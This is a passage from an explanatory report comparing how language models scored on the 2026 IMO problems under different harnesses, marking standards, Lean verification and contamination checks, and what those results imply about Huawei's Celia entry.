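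The amount of arithmetic also doesn't show how much hardware a company needs. NVIDIA's total, spread over 4,785 GPU-hours, averages about 15 trillion operations per second per GPU, a tiny fraction of what a GB200 can do. When a model writes one token at a time, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and some GPUs may also have been idle between rounds.

Memory also sets the minimum hardware for repeating the run. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, the RL specialist's download page, recommends at least eight B200 GPUs with about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. The download is free and the licence permits commercial use, but 郑 argues that the hardware requirement leaves real control with those who own large amounts of computing power. At the speed of the contest run, eight GPUs would take about 25 days to complete the same 4,785 GPU-hours. A university group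 could manage that for one set of six problems but would struggle to repeat the experiments behind the design. Moshkov and colleagues ran most of those experiments on 30 problems because the full set of 200 was too expensive.

NVIDIA has since applied the same approach outside mathematics. *One Model Family, Two Gold-Level Results* (2026), a company post of 7 October, reports both the IMO score and a gold-level result at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent contest in programming.

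## How other systems did on the same problems without official marking

After the Shanghai papers became public, several groups tested language models on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 each earned full marks at least once, though no IMO marker graded any of the proofs. Moonshot AI is a Chinese company, and anyone can download Kimi K3's weights.

### Public models with few tools

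*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports a test of eight models by Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name. Each model received a problem and one instruction, to submit its strongest complete solution, and its only tool was the one for submitting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs from zero to seven without knowing which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The graders had a marking scheme and reference solutions, including some in Lean.

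| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
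| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash's gold medal for 12 cents depended on partial credit. It fully solved only Problems 1, 4 and 5, which are worth 21 points, and got another nine for incomplete solutions to Problems 2, 3 and 6. Its total of 30 was one point above the gold cutoff. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro reached 30 in the same way.

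IMO markers rarely give that much credit for incomplete solutions. Of the 72 scores below seven that the 36 students compared earlier, from six teams, received on these three problems, only 11 were above one. Cline's graders gave these three models nine scores on the same problems, all between two and four. If each incomplete solution had earned one point, as NVIDIA's did from the official markers, the three models would have had 24 points and a silver medal. Kimi K3 would have dropped from 35 to 30 and kept its gold.

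Cline also gave every model several attempts and kept the best score on each problem, partly because faults in the harness had spoiled some of the early runs. This can raise a score a lot. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem half the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. An official entrant can also write many drafts, but it must choose one before a marker sees any of them. The prices in the table cover only each model's single best run, so getting those 30 points cost more than 12 cents.

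### What a more elaborate harness adds

Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues compared harnesses in *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) by running five models on the six problems in three set-ups: the model provider's web interface, the provider's own coding agent, and AutoFyn, a harness that most of the team had built at the company SignalPilot Labs.

AutoFyn works in rounds, each starting a fresh session so that the model does not have to keep hours of earlier text in its context. Instead, the model receives a written record of what has worked, what has failed and what to try next. A coordinating agent then sends other agents to explore approaches, plan a proof, write it and review it.

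AutoFyn's review includes a search for counterexamples. It tests small and extreme cases when a proof claims a bound, and uses a computer algebra program to check for discrepancies when a proof relies on a calculation. A counterexample refutes a step, but failing to find one doesn't prove the step correct. The search could easily miss the error in the tempting wrong argument for Problem 3, since Evan Chen's counterexample needs five segments of carefully chosen lengths.

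Hasan's team marked more strictly than Cline. A proof got seven points only if it was complete, and zero if any essential step was missing. A leading model that had not written the proof audited each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Marking began only after the runs had ended, so no system could use its grades to improve its proofs. Some proofs must have lost only a point or two for minor faults, because sevens and zeros alone can't add up to GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 40.

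| Model | Provider's agent | Score there | Score in AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | Zcode | 20.7 | 32.0 |

The scores of the last three models are averages over three runs. All three scored below the gold cutoff in their providers' agents and above it in AutoFyn. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, improved the most, from bronze level to gold level.

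These three models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, nine in each kind of agent. If they got zero for it, as the marking standard implies, no run could score more than 35. GLM 5.2 averaged 32 in AutoFyn, so it would have lost only nine points on the other five problems over three runs. That allows at most one zero in those 15 attempts, so it would have solved Problems 2 and 6 almost every time, although it scored zero on both in Cline's test.

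Hasan and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the improvement. The harnesses differed in how long they ran, which tools they had, whether they could retrieve information and how many agents they used. Solutions to all six problems were presumably online by then, so agents with retrieval could have copied them. But an agent that had looked up Problems 2 and 6 would probably have looked up Problem 3 too, so the 18 failures on Problem 3 suggest that AutoFyn's gains came from more work on the proofs rather than from copying.

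### Proofs checked by computer

Formal proofs avoid much of the uncertainty about marking. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, credited a solution only if it was mathematically correct and came with a Lean proof that passed the check. By this standard, their system solved all six problems with GPT-5.6 Sol and again with Kimi K3.

The system divides the work between separate sessions. A worker writes a proof, and a reviewer compares it with the original problem. The reviewer can't see the worker's reasoning or edit the draft, so it is less likely to repeat the worker's mistakes or fix a gap without reporting it. If it finds a fault, the worker has to revise the proof. The worker can also search a wiki of lemmas from the system's completed proofs. Finally, a program called Comparator checks that the submission proves the given theorem without adding its own axioms.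 Checking only that the proof compiles could miss an added axiom.

The Lean versions of the IMO problems came from Axiom, which develops its own formal prover, AxiomProver. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, eight of them within the exam time. An official proctor sent the company the problems as each part of the exam began. Although it is not an IMO score, the result is good evidence that a formal prover can handle new contest problems.

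Starting from a Lean statement changes the task, because someone has already worked out exactly what the problem means. It can also reveal part of the solution. A formal version of Problem 3 must either include the formula for Liu's share or leave a place for it. If the formula were included, the system would still have to prove a difficult theorem but would not have to find the answer. IMO entrants are given the problem in words and marked on a proof in words, and a system that can produce a correct Lean proof may not be able to write a clear one in English.

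*Magenta*, by contrast, starts from the problem as written. One model, the reasoner, solves it in prose and gives an answer. A second model translates the problem and that answer into a Lean statement, and a third judges whether the translation is faithful. The judge must reject a statement that drops a condition, changes a number or adds an assumption that makes the problem trivial. Another model then tries to prove the accepted statement, using the prose solution as its plan.

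When the proof fails, the judge determines whether the error is in the Lean code or in the mathematics. If the mathematics is right, the system keeps the solution and repairs only the code. On one problem from the AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, the reasoner had written π⁷ instead of π⁶. Rewriting the Lean code could not have fixed that, so the judge sent the problem back to the reasoner.

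This system solved all six IMO problems using K2-Horizon-7B, a reasoner with seven billion parameters, alongside larger models. The model that translates into Lean has 32 billion parameters, and the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion. Much of the success may be due to these two models and the separate prover. The result also depends on the judge having read each statement correctly, so the paper calls the output a "soft certificate".

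### Why one model gets several scores

Four models appear in more than one of these tests.

| Model | Cline | Provider's agent, Hasan and colleagues | AutoFyn, Hasan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 40 | 42 | 6 of 6 problems |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 42 | 42 | |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | | | 6 of 6 problems |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 20.7 | 32 | |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored at or near the maximum in every test, and Cline reports that other groups also got 42 from it with different harness settings. Its lowest score, 40, came in Codex, where it had more tools than in Cline's test, so tools don't explain the difference. Cline kept the best of several attempts, while Hasan's markers probably deducted two points for a minor fault. A two-point gap is too small to show much about the model.

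Kimi K3's results vary much more. It left Problems 2 and 6 incomplete in Cline's test but solved both in Zhang's system, where a reviewer and a proof checker could send its work back.

GLM 5.2 got almost the same score from Cline's graders as it did in its provider's agent, although the marking differed. Cline's graders gave it no points for Problems 2, 3 and 6, so it had no partial credit to lose under a stricter standard. DeepSeek V4 Flash could have lost up to nine points under the same change.

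A score also means less if a model had access to the solutions. The IMO published the problems after the training cutoff of every model that Hasan's team used, so none of those models could have learned the answers in training. An agent could still find a solution online while it works, so Cline gave its models no browser, told them not to use the internet and checked the records of their runs. Zhang and colleagues also report no leakage in their tests and note that they used the latest contests. But their paper came out in October, and the later a test is run, the more carefully researchers have to rule out both training on the solutions and looking them up.

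*Magenta* checks for memorised answers by rewording problems without changing the underlying question, and reports that the system still performs well. This is good evidence against simple recall of a familiar text, but weaker evidence against having seen the key idea, since a model that had read a solution to Problem 3 might still compare groups of segments if the stick became a rope.

### What these runs suggest about Celia

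By early autumn, several public models could get full marks on the Shanghai problems, some of them with very simple software. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all six for about three dollars. These results make Huawei's score of 42 easier to believe. Huawei would not have needed a breakthrough in AI to match them, since it had a specially tuned agent, could use as much computation as it wanted and had good reason to prepare for this contest.

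GLM 5.2 and the two weaker Claude models did not solve Problem 3 even with better harnesses. NVIDIA's Nemotron entry, which scored 30 points overall, also failed on it despite a large search. Kimi K3 solved it in Cline's test with only a submission tool. Since Celia solved the problem, its underlying model was probably stronger than GLM 5.2 on this type of problem, unless Lean or a much larger search made up the difference.

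One news site linked the entry to Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro, and that model's size would not rule it out. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which uses fewer parameters per token (about 13 billion), solved three of the six problems without an elaborate harness. However, training matters as much as size, and no published test shows how openPangu 2.0 Pro does on these problems.

The same results make Huawei's score less distinctive. Once several systems solve everything, the contest can't rank them, because a system that finds every proof immediately gets the same 42 points as one that fails hundreds of times first. On the 2026 physics theory paper, where Celia lost 1.4 points, Zhang and colleagues report full marks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. A language model graded those answers against the official scheme and people checked the grades, so the comparison with Celia is not exact. Still, these results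 give no reason to think Huawei was ahead of the best public models.

Huawei could fairly reply that official entrants faced a harder test because they could submit only one solution per problem, had a deadline and had not seen the marking schemes. They also received the problems on the day of the exam, when there was much less online about the problems. Cline chose the best attempt after grading, which those conditions would not have allowed.

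Official marking is an advantage, but it matters less for perfect scores than for those near a medal cutoff. When official markers and a jury of AI models both graded NVIDIA's entry, they disagreed only on the two incomplete solutions. The four proofs they agreed on are too few to settle the matter, and an AI grader can miss a gap. But generous partial credit can't inflate a perfect score, and Lean would have rejected a faulty step in the formal proofs behind the results from Zhang's team.

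Outsiders can also examine more of the unofficial work. Cline published its models' solutions, and Hasan's team archived every graded proof along with its audit. Huawei's proofs remain unavailable. Huawei's score of 42, like RedNote's, is better certified than any of the unofficial scores, but the certification covers only six proofs and does not show that Celia is better at mathematics than a public model that solved the same problems a few weeks later.

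By autumn, attention had moved from contests to open research problems. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an internal model, which Liu counts as 722 manuscripts. On 20 November, the mathematician L. Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
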